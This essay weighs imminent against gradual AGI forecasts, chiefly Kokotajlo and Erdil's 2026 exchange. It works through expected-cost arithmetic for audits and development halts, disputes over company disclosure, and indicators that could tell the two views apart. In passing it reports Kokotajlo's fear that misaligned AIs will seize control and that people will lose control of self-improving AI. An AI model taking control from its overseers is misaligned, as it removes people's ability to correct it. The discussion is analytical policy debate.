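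The two teams no longer share the prediction about strong AGI, which nobody can check until 2029. Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in a podcast published on November 27, 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they differ mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%.

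Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. He thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence in this. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate after that.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their odds is not huge, and that at either figure the world needs a serious plan and does not have one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence safe may require a global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a few years unless companies slow down substantially. They also disagree about how well powerful AIs would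 treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

Erdil is an unusual supporter of the gradual view because he sees a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which is very high for someone who thinks AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probability to their view, so we cannot conclude from this conversation that they would accept the same plan.

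### Preparing needlessly and being unprepared

People who disagree about the odds of an intelligence explosion can support the same plan if preparing costs much less than being unprepared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explosion before 2029 would cause a loss of 100 if nobody had prepared. Cheap measures, such as audits, government experts and emergency plans, cost 1 and reduce the loss to 60. Adding a three-year halt in AI development costs another 15 and reduces the loss to 20. The last three columns give the expected total cost for people who put the chance of an explosion at 5%, 20% and 50%.

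| Plan | Total if no explosion | Total if explosion | At 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Cheap measures | 1 | 61 | 4 | 13 | 31 |
| Cheap measures and a halt | 16 | 36 | 17 | 20 | 26 |

The cheap measures are worthwhile whenever the chance of an explosion is above 2.5% (1/40), so all three people should prefer them to doing nothing. The halt is worth adding only if the chance is above 37.5% (15/40), so someone with Kokotajlo's odds should support it and someone with Erdil's should not.

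This reasoning can justify a halt even when the danger is very unlikely. If the imagined loss were 10,000 instead of 100, and each measure prevented the same share of it, the halt would be worthwhile at a probability of less than 0.4%. Sarma and colleagues warn that such arguments can justify almost any precaution, since its drawbacks are easy to overlook. Rules may favor large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research they keep people from starting.

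Measures that are useful even if no explosion comes offer a better basis for agreement. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, which would help whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on the 2025 workshop, adds defenses against cyberattacks and preparations for upheaval in the labor market. If the cheap measures in the example brought ordinary benefits worth 1, they would have no net cost, and even someone who thought an explosion impossible could accept them.

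Narayanan has since identified another measure that both sides might accept, which is to regulate fully closed loops, in which AI improves itself without people. He considers this a more important and practical target than the amount of computing power a company uses. He expects people to remain essential to AI research anyway, because much of the work between tasks is too hard to specify for an AI. On his view, requiring people to stay in the process would sacrifice little. On Kokotajlo's view, the same rule could prevent a disaster, but only if companies were willing to give up much of the speed that full automation would bring.

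### Where agreement stops

The two sides find it hardest to agree on measures that would have large downsides if the danger turned out to be distant. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* notes that "pacing" could mean many different policies. It says that nobody should decide lightly to slow AI progress, because advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures. It also warns that a backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

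The cost of a measure also depends on whether anyone can undo it. The halt in the example costs 5 a year for three years. If governments could not lift it and it lasted ten years, it would cost 50, more than the 40 it could save, and would not be worthwhile even if an explosion were certain. An expiry date would limit the cost, but someone with Erdil's odds of 20% would still oppose the halt unless its total cost fell below 8 (20% of 40).

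Each side could accept the principle of avoiding irreversible mistakes and still reject the other's policy, because both waiting and restricting AI can have irreversible effects. Kokotajlo's main fear is that misaligned AIs will take control, after which it would be too late to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more that restrictions will leave a few companies in lasting control of AI.

Even measures that take little effort can cause disputes once someone has to write the rules. Both teams want outsiders to know about rapid progress inside AI companies, and METR's access to Anthropic was a step toward that, despite the redactions. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that publication might help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is skeptical of this reason and points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public.

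Toner and colleagues found that participants at the workshop disagreed about whether a law should require companies to disclose more. Some participants with government experience said that companies already share useful information informally. A legal duty might lead the companies' lawyers to restrict that sharing. As a possible compromise, companies could give governments the sensitive details and publish a more general report, but outside researchers would still be unable to check the most important claims.

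### Evidence that could separate the two futures

The joint essay ended with a promise to develop metrics that would show which future was approaching. A metric is useful for this only if one side expects a particular result much more than the other does. Suppose a reader thinks the imminent view has a 20% chance of being right. If supporters of that view put the chance of a record benchmark score at 95%, and supporters of the gradual view put it at 90%, a record should raise the reader's estimate only to 21%. If they put the chance that experts will accept an AI agent's research paper next year at 60% and 20% respectively, an acceptance should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 43%.

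Not every proposed test meets this standard. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests five ways to tell ordinary technological change from a complete break with the past. One is whether simple trends still predict AI performance, but this cannot separate the two views because *AI 2027* also predicts continuous progress. Two others are whether computing power, energy and data still limit AI, and whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm. A fourth is whether labor markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. This is informative, but the answer may come too late to prepare. The most useful of the five is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight.

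The table combines this test with indicators from Toner and colleagues and others. Some of the expected results are inferences from the two views.

| Indicator | Result that favors the imminent view | Result that favors the gradual view | Can outsiders check it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research as automation rises | The pace keeps rising too | The pace levels off | Partly, through METR's estimate for Anthropic |
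| Open-ended research by AI agents | Experts accept the work | Agents keep failing at judgment and originality | Yes |
| Work left for human researchers | It shrinks toward nothing | It moves to tasks that AI can't yet do | Only with company records |
| Learning unfamiliar work | AI needs little new data | Each field needs its own data and trials | Poorly, because few good tests exist |
| Gap between internal and public models | It widens | It stays small | Only if companies disclose it |
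| Effects outside AI companies | They follow soon after AI automates research | They take years or decades | Yes, but perhaps too late |

The table omits the share of AI research done by AI because a high share would not help decide between the two views. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure had reached 26% by August 2026, though its definition may differ from theirs. But Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI does every task that people can specify, so passing 50% would not count against his view. He also notes that Anthropic's figure for its highest level of automation was still 0%. It is more informative to track how the pace of progress changes as automation rises, which METR could measure again within months.

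Open-ended research is the easiest of these indicators for outsiders to check now. Toner and colleagues describe AI research tasks as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, producing ideas and setting strategy. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents they tested could do the engineering but not produce the ideas. They plan to test newer models on more papers, which would show how quickly AI is moving up the ladder. The speed matters because evidence about the highest tasks may appear only shortly before AI automates all of them.

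Both sides can keep their views after one surprising result. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI that struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once developers fix them. To reduce this problem, both sides could publish the probability they give each possible result before each test.

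Kokotajlo and Erdil have both made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo would probably expect both too, so seeing them happen would be little help in deciding who is right. Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence in 2027, which Erdil considers unlikely. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, that would be some evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, though he has said that the full automation of AI research might not come until 2028 or 2029.
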